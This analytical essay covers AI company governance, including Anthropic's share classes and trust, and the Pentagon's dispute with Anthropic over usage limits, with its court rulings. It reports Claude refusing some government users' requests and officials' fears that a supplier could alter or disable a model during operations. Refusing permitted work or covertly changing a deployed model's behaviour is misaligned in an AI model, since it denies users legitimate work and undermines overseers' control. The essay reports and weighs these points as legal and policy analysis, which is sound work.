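*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses the history of Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company known for its progressive politics, to explain why someone who wanted a strong guardian might also let stockholders dismiss it. By the paper's count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money from profit-seeking investors while letting self-appointed guardians override those investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit.

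When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give an independent board of 11 primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever chose the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations. It also filled two of the board's seats. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and only they could remove one another. The board was in charge of the company's charitable giving and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in any way that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

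For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. By the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan in 2008 to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the directors objected that closing it would betray the company's mission.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Israeli law bars a seller from refusing customers because of where they live, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements and keep selling in Israel. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the company announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel through some other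 arrangement, and the board disowned that promise in a separate statement to NBC.

Customers boycotted Unilever in response, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor got involved. The directors sued Unilever. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the group lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

In 2022 Unilever gave Zinger everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, where he had previously depended on a licence that Ben & Jerry's could decline to renew. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses into a separate company, so the board's decisions can no longer hurt the rest of the group. Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the directors harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of their own mission. They call the danger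 of a repeat "Ben & Jerry's risk".

### Why it might happen at an AI company

Mission guardians are usually criticised for doing too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares pressure them into giving way. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians can also do too much. Guardians' pay can't be tied to how much humanity benefits, as managers' pay can be tied to profits, and no one can dismiss them for poor judgement. A few determined people can therefore pursue their own reading of a broad mission at other people's expense, with nothing to correct them before they do damage.

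Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman. The directors nearly destroyed the value of the investors' stakes, and several researchers known for their concern about safety later left to found competitors. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

Fried and Reiter suggested in May 2026 that Anthropic had avoided this, perhaps because of its override, which at that time let a supermajority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They call the override a "kill switch" and expect it to deter trustees from reckless decisions, but admit that it also makes trustees more likely to do too little. They predict that few companies will ever again install guardians whom investors cannot remove.

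Two failures are a small sample, and Ben & Jerry's is an awkward example of guardians with too much power. Unilever could give the licensee permanent rights against the board's wishes, so the directors could start a fight but lacked the power to win it. They ended up worse off than if they had stayed silent, but without an independent board Unilever would presumably have kept selling in Israel. A company as large as Unilever can also lose market value over several years for many reasons. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes it covers.

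The paper's more useful point for AI is about how precisely a mission is defined. The ice cream company's directors had a written list of priorities, including sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone for cows, and a charter that called the mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter argue that the Israel decision fitted neither the list nor the charter. Anthropic's purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, is far broader, so a trustee could use it to justify almost any position on a contested question, such as military work, and would be harder to accuse of straying from it.

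They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies do society much good, since rivals without guardians will take whatever business those companies refuse. This objection applies even if the guardians are perfectly wise.

### Who holds the votes after the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each had closed. The company now has five classes of stock.

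| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A holders | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
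| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The founders' share of the general vote decides who fills the three board seats that the trust does not fill, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute that share. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, so together they hold roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% without losing the controlling vote. According to Rijo, two charitable shareholders have irrevocably handed their votes to Dario Amodei, so giving shares to charity does not always give away the votes.

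Founder control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company. It also lapses for any vote on which most of them cannot agree. The founders' share of the vote then splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so a proposal that Class A holders favour by 60% to 40% passes. This is the main circumstance in which ordinary shareholders decide anything. Anthropic warns in the filing that they otherwise "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

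The power to override the trust survived the listing, but different shareholders now hold it. On Mowshowitz's reading of the preliminary prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, with the employees presumably acting through their Class E stock. Outside investors appear to have lost the ability to start an override themselves, since all the Class A stock together carries less than half the votes when shares are counted in the general way. The override that Fried and Reiter described protected investors from the trustees. It now does so only if the founders and employees side with the investors, which weakens Fried and Reiter's case that Anthropic is a safer investment than OpenAI.

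### Three possible conflicts

If investors wanted Anthropic to release a model sooner than its directors thought safe, they would lose any vote, because the trust and the founders together elect the whole board. Amazon and Google, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, have no general vote. Shareholders might sue, but the law protects directors of a public benefit corporation who make an informed choice without a conflict of interest.

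Some investors would have more influence through Anthropic's need for money than through their shares. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. It can therefore get through a delay of some months, but in the long run it needs revenue that only new models are likely to bring. Google has up to another $10 billion to provide, subject to conditions. Broadcom finances up to $42 billion of Anthropic's equipment rent at 9% interest, which rises to 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. Zinner cautions that a supplier's holding such rights does not prove that it has used them to pressure the company. Suppliers may not need to, because directors can read the contracts and anticipate the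 consequences.

If the founders and the trust disagreed, the trust would start with the stronger formal position. Its four directors could dismiss the chief executive, and the founders could not prevent this with their majority of the general vote, because that vote doesn't extend to those four seats. The trust does not fully control the seats, however, because one of them has an additional approval requirement. If that seat were empty, the board could split three to three.

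The founders' best response would be to win over the staff, who generally know them and may never have met a trustee. At OpenAI in 2023, employees brought back a dismissed chief executive by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's employees could, according to Mowshowitz, achieve the same result by voting with the founders. They would do better to stay, because an employee who joins a competitor forfeits the Class E stock. The founders would probably win if most employees opposed the trust, and would probably lose if the staff sided with the trust or were divided.

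A buyer could not take over the company on the stock market, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote. A merger needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders could refuse it. Directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to take the highest price. An offer of $166 a share, double the listing price, would raise the value of each founder's stake by about $20 billion, or $4 billion after the promised donations, but the trustees would gain nothing.

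But the employees would also gain from a sale. If they and the founders both wanted to sell, they could use the override against the trustees, the only people with no money at stake. The override threatens the mission most in a sale, when the trust is most needed. Public shareholders could not force or stop the sale.

### The case for keeping investors out

Defenders of this design would say that an investor who cannot speed up a release has not suffered an injustice, because the structure is meant to prevent investors from doing so. Shareholders collect the profits from a powerful model and bear little of the harm it might do to strangers, so letting them make the final decision would restore the incentive that the trust exists to weaken. Anthropic presents the trust as an attempt to fit corporate governance to the unusual challenges and opportunities of transformative AI. When Anthropic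 announced Bernanke's appointment, he said the outcome would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". Even Fried and Reiter agree that guardians who cost investors money while advancing the mission have done what they were meant to do.

Investors also knew from the prospectus that their votes would seldom count, and the shares still closed above the offer price on the day the offering was completed. Technology founders often keep control through special shares, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980 such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This doesn't prove that founder control helps, because the most sought-after companies are the ones that can get investors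 to accept it.

The defence is more convincing for the trust than for the founders. Trustees have no shares, so at least they are clearly not holding on to power for the money. The founders have stakes worth about $20 billion each at the offer price. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan, quotes a draft of the filing in which Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but the description comes from the company they run.

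### Power in a few hands

Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research but objects that it leaves decisions about safety, access and acceptable uses to a very small group. Seven founders and four trustees, none of them elected by outsiders, now determine who sits on the board. In 2026, Anthropic used its control over acceptable uses to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Whether or not that refusal was right, voters had no say in who made it.

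According to this objection, the mission guardian itself gathers power while serving the public only in name. There is little evidence that the trustees are doing this. The founders gave them a great deal of power on a published timetable, and they have not obviously tried to extend it. They also left their deciding board seat empty for months, which a body seeking power would be unlikely to do. If anything, that vacancy supports the older worry that guardians do too little.

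The founders' power is harder to justify. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors and the holders of preferred stock, who were investors, elected one. Now the founders' share decides all three. The trust's four seats already prevented investors from controlling the board, so Anthropic could have let public shareholders elect the other three directors without giving them control. Instead, it chose the arrangement that left the founders with more power. One defense is that investors with a majority of the general vote might eventually have used the override to abolish the trust, which the founders' share prevents. But the same share makes the trust's survival depend on the founders' goodwill.

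The founders have a claim on the profits, so they are not a mission guardian in the strict sense. Their gain in power is therefore evidence about the people who own and run a company, but only slight evidence about public-interest institutions. It does suggest that a sincere mission can justify owners' power as readily as an official's.

This balance will end when too few founders remain for them to keep their share. The trust's share does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Public shareholders would elect three directors, and the trustees would still elect four. The trustees at that time will have been chosen by earlier trustees, and some may never have worked with a founder.

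## The state against a company: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic limits what customers may do with Claude, and in early 2026 the US Department of War demanded that the company remove the limits on the department's use. The dispute led to two lawsuits, in which the parties filed emails, memos and sworn statements. Judge Rita Lin used these filings to write a detailed history of the dispute in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

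### From the contract to the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026 Claude Gov's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions on it, so it relied on the contract.

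For almost two years the department did not treat the prohibitions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to expand the department's use of AI.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this general policy by ordering that every contract through which the department buys AI services include an "any lawful use" term. A supplier that accepts the term gives up the right to set limits stricter than the law's, and the department's lawyers become the first to judge what the law allows.

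Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two old prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email from December to early March. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, but the public argument was sharper. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and news reports quoted Hegseth as rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

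Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, and force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

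Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### The orders against Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Department of War and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".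 Taken literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as running their payroll.

Agencies with no military role obeyed within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ended all use of it.

The formal justification came afterwards, on Monday, March 2, when Michael signed a four-page memo describing Anthropic as a hostile party that might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic insisted on restrictive terms, sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and became hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Hegseth designated the company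 the next day. In its appeal brief, Anthropic distinguished two designations, one under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and one under section 4713 of title 41. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress sends challenges under section 4713 directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Lin suspended the orders before her on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, in an order reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The United States was then at war, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of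 War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains vital AI technology during a conflict.

### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

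The government argued that it would have acted the same way without Anthropic's public statements. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the orders came only after Anthropic rejected the contract term. This is a serious argument, since refusing to sell on the buyer's terms is not in itself a political statement. Lin answered by pointing to the department's conduct. The restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the disagreement reached the newspapers. Michael's memo cited the company's public statements as a reason for distrust. The government also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the "any lawful use" term would not have removed the supposed danger.

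On due process, Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic of its concerns and heard the company's reply before acting. She thought a reply could have corrected a basic mistake about the technology. Once a Claude model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or switch it off. A new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before deciding whether to install it. Michael stated under oath on March 17 that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions.

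Lin also found that the designation did not meet the conditions of section 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 to address the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly argued over a contract. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted in standard language that none was available, but left out the explanation. The department's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

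The ban on commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic was the easiest part of the case. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. They asked Lin to treat it as something Hegseth could not have meant, but he had never withdrawn it.

Anthropic lost one claim outright, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown that he clearly lacked authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. Lin also ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She stressed that the department may choose its own AI supplier and end its dealings with Anthropic by lawful means.

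### The appeals court's ruling of September 25

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Section 4713, which Congress passed in 2018, is worded more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use.

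The majority concluded that a supplier can meet this definition without ill will. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean only declining to allow it. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles and to refuse certain tasks, so on these definitions it manipulates the product and denies some of its functions. Katsas accepted that the company's motives might be noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

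The majority was also unpersuaded by Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an anonymous site's detailed account of the opinion, the judges answered that the department cannot keep using AI "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic decides how to train. Katsas had raised this at the hearing in May, saying that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box".

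The majority relied on the fact that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor whose software used Claude. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

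Lin had considered similar evidence and given it little weight. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to solve the problem. She found no sign that the executive had tried to stop anything in the military operation, and Amodei had told the department before February 27 that the company had no objection.

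Bot Mutiny reports that the majority also let Hegseth break completely with Anthropic instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude to find a narrower remedy. It held that the need for speed justified giving notice afterwards. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, considered the company's reply, and declined on June 3 to reverse its decision. On free speech, the judges found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

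Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had told Anthropic's lawyer that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". In her written dissent, she noted that the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so she took it to cover other deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She found support in the law's history, which shows that Congress was worried about hostile actors. In her view, the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

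The statute's wording gives some support to each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs in its list and replaced the older law's "adversary" with "any person", and both choices favour the majority. But if refusing to allow a use counts as denying a function, the definition covers almost every software company with a restrictive licence. Their only remaining protection is that the secretary must find the exclusion necessary for national security and milder measures unavailable, and the majority deferred heavily to the secretary on both findings.

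### How far the rulings conflict

| Issue | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Milder measures | Hegseth never seriously considered them | He could reasonably prefer a clean break |
| Notice | Needed before the government acted | Sufficient afterwards |
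| Main reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |

The difference between the statutes explains why Anthropic could be a supply chain risk under one and not the other. Bot Mutiny quotes the appeals judges as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. That difference does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive, which is a question of fact. Lin was judging the designation and the two social media posts, which are full of complaints about Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, while the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713. The courts also described the speech differently. The appeals court's majority based its conclusion on Anthropic's support for regulation, whereas Lin focused mainly on the company's public criticism of the department's demands, which is harder to separate from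 its refusal to meet them.

Neither ruling settles whether Claude is more dangerous to the department than other models. A model could pass every test and still fail in a situation its testers did not think of, which supports Rao's worry about black boxes. But the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other opaque model. A rival could train the same reluctance into its system without disclosing it. The department singled out the company that had announced its limits, and other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to announce theirs.

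The department can still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts and from the work contractors do for the department. Lin's ruling removed the wider bans, so contractors can use Claude in their other business, and civilian agencies can buy it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed panels that had sided with the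 executive. The case was still open in mid-November. The government had separately appealed against Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The department's main argument is that Anthropic's managers lack democratic authority. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. It argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

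The department had a concrete reason to worry about this. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. Commanders would not want to depend on a supplier answering the phone. In Lin's court, according to Lawfare, the government also raised the concern that undisclosed guardrails, built to suit the company's private view of morality, could endanger soldiers and civilians.

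But a supplier that declines to sell something has a veto only if the buyer cannot get it elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The argument is stronger once the armed forces have built a model into their systems, since replacing it takes months. That delay is a good reason to keep a second supplier ready, or to leave a supplier whose terms no longer suit, but it does not explain why a civilian agency should stop using Claude.

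NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. If so, the prohibitions would have restricted it little in the near term, and the dispute was mostly about who would interpret them in doubtful cases and whether they would bind later officials. The department could reasonably object to needing a company's permission, even for things it never planned to do, and Anthropic could as reasonably answer that the department could abandon a stated intention more easily than a contract.

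Anthropic gave different reasons for its two prohibitions. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that mistakes could be grave. This is like a manufacturer's warning about a product's limits, and Anthropic knows more than the department does about how its models fail. Amodei presented the proposals as based on that knowledge, not as second-guessing military expertise. The department could reply that it tests the models itself and bears responsibility for the result.

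Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, but its objection to mass surveillance was mainly about the law. Amodei argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to assemble a profile of one person from records the government may lawfully read. Profiling a million people would take more than 80 years of full-time work, so nobody needed a law against it. A thousand copies of an AI model, each working at the analyst's speed around the clock, would finish in a week. An "any lawful use" term would permit this unless a law forbade it.

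That seems a good argument for a new law, but less clearly one for letting a company fill the gap, because Anthropic has no special expertise here and is making a political judgement about how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Still, Anthropic's prohibition left Congress free to act and the department free to buy from someone else. A mistaken refusal by one supplier is usually easier to reverse than a surveillance programme, though in a war the delay could matter.

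### Coercion and selective virtue

People can accept the department's right to choose its weapons and still object to how it treated Anthropic. Fifteen outside briefs supported the company in Washington. They came from civil liberties groups, former military leaders, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, joined one, and Alan Rozenshtein, McDonnell's co-author, filed his own. The briefs show that the objection was not confined to Anthropic's friends or to one political party, but they don't prove it correct. Technology companies also have an obvious interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers.

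Their common concern was coercion. An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere. The government can also cut the supplier off from other customers, label it a security threat and warn of prosecution. Trade associations told Lin that contracts had ended and partnerships had frozen, and that their members feared similar treatment. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies wrote that the orders would discourage experts from openly discussing the technology's dangers. If companies accept the government's terms for fear of the penalty, their agreement is poor evidence that the terms are reasonable.

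Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act made the coercion plainer. Critics found it contradictory to call Anthropic both essential to national security and a danger to it in the same week. Both claims can be true, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to a department that depends on it. But forcing a resentful company to keep providing models makes little sense if the department fears sabotage. That fear is also hard to reconcile with the government's interest in Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. In April White House officials discussed collaborating on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

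Anthropic's conduct is open to criticism too. Sanders and Schneier would not presume that either side was acting for the public, and the company's terms support that caution. The terms protected Americans from mass surveillance but not foreigners, who generally already have less protection under US law. They also allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not reliable enough, which leaves it free to build a better model for such weapons later. A critic could fairly call the company's refusal selective, since it was narrow and earned Anthropic a reputation for principle while it continued to supply the armed forces.

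The charge is a fair description, but it is less convincing as an accusation of bad faith. Anthropic never claimed to oppose military work, and a government's surveillance of its own voters threatens democracy in a way that foreign intelligence usually does not. A company with much wider prohibitions would probably not have had a military contract at all. Still, Anthropic alone chose whom to protect, and the people its terms left out could not contest that choice.

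### What the dispute is evidence of

The order to military contractors is the best evidence for the claim that public bodies pursue power, because milder means were plainly available. A secretary ordered private companies to stop trading with a critic. His own lawyers conceded that no law allowed it, and Amodei had already offered to help the department move away from Anthropic. The appeals court in Washington reviewed only the company's exclusion from the department's own supply chain, so its decision does not affect this evidence. Even if that exclusion was lawful and sensible, the order to contractors went far beyond it.

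The dispute is weaker evidence that the department's structure caused the punishment. The department had accepted the same two prohibitions under two presidents, and it signed the $200 million agreement under Trump. Between July 2025 and February 2026, its policy and its leaders' view of Anthropic changed, but its legal form did not. Its officials also differed, with Michael close to a deal by email while Hegseth was punishing the company in public. The department's size and its power over contractors made the punishment possible, but particular people chose to impose it.

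The evidence about Anthropic's motives is also mixed. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so losing it alone would have been a modest loss. But by the time Amodei gave his final refusal, Hegseth had threatened to do much more than end the agreement. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of orders could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value. The company had a reason to give the court a high estimate, but more than a hundred business customers did contact it with doubts about being associated with it. A firm interested only in the next year's profit would probably have signed.

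That suggests profit was not the main motive, but does not rule it out. Anthropic may have expected to win in court, or thought its other customers and staff would value a company that kept its word. The government noted that Anthropic's revenue and valuation rose in the following months. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended most of the orders by then, and a growing AI company might have gained customers anyway. Anthropic said it refused because dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Because Anthropic has a mission structure, its refusal cannot show what an ordinary profit-seeking firm would do.

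It is also uncertain whether the refusal made anyone safer, because the department denied planning the prohibited uses and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. The clearest protection went to Anthropic itself and came from a public institution, the federal court. Lin could rule against the president because federal judges serve for life, and neither the administration nor the company could remove her for her ruling.

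## When companies resist the state, help it or try to steer it

Within hours of the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, Scientific American reported. xAI had signed a similar deal a few days earlier, and Google followed in April. Anyone who argues that something about profit-seeking firms leads them to protect the public has to explain the conduct of these three companies as well as Anthropic's.

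### What xAI, OpenAI and Google accepted

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave each of the four companies an award worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Until February 2026, Claude was the only one of their models on the classified systems. xAI agreed to "all lawful use" of its Grok model there before Hegseth had met Amodei, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Fear of being punished as Anthropic was therefore cannot explain xAI's decision.

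OpenAI's terms are harder to classify. The company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely resemble the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. But the contract lets the department use the models for all lawful purposes, and many of its limits restate existing rules. For example, the models may not independently direct weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause forbids nothing where no rule requires such control. OpenAI says a later change of policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed. The published extract supports this only in part, since it cites the January 2023 version of the department's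 weapons directive but elsewhere refers simply to "Department policy".

OpenAI relied more on technical controls than on contract wording. Its models run only in the cloud, so a drone that must fly without a connection cannot use them. The company controls the safety filters, and its own security-cleared engineers work alongside the department's users. OpenAI can also run automated checks for forbidden uses, whereas Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov. These controls might protect people better than a strict contract that nobody can monitor. But a model in a data centre can still suggest targets to anyone connected to it, and outsiders cannot judge how well the checks work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the government blacked out the whole section on oversight in the contract papers, which the news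 site obtained through a lawsuit.

The first version of the deal lasted three days. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". A boycott petition gathered more than 2.5 million signatures, according to *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, an essay by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. On March 2 OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. This closed a gap, because US agencies can lawfully buy such data without a warrant. The ban covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not apply to information about Americans that the system gathers while doing something else. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National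 Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement.

According to its page, OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asked the department to offer every developer the same terms. This contradicts PauseAI's further claim that no other developer had spoken up for Anthropic.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's signed contract with the Pentagon includes a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document containing the clause. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement hours later. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked "draft".

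Google conceded more in its agreement of April 27, which allows "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The agreement includes wording that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers who spoke to *Fortune* thought this did not bind the department. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. He found no such duty in the public parts of OpenAI's contract, though he noted that the unpublished parts might weaken its guarantees.

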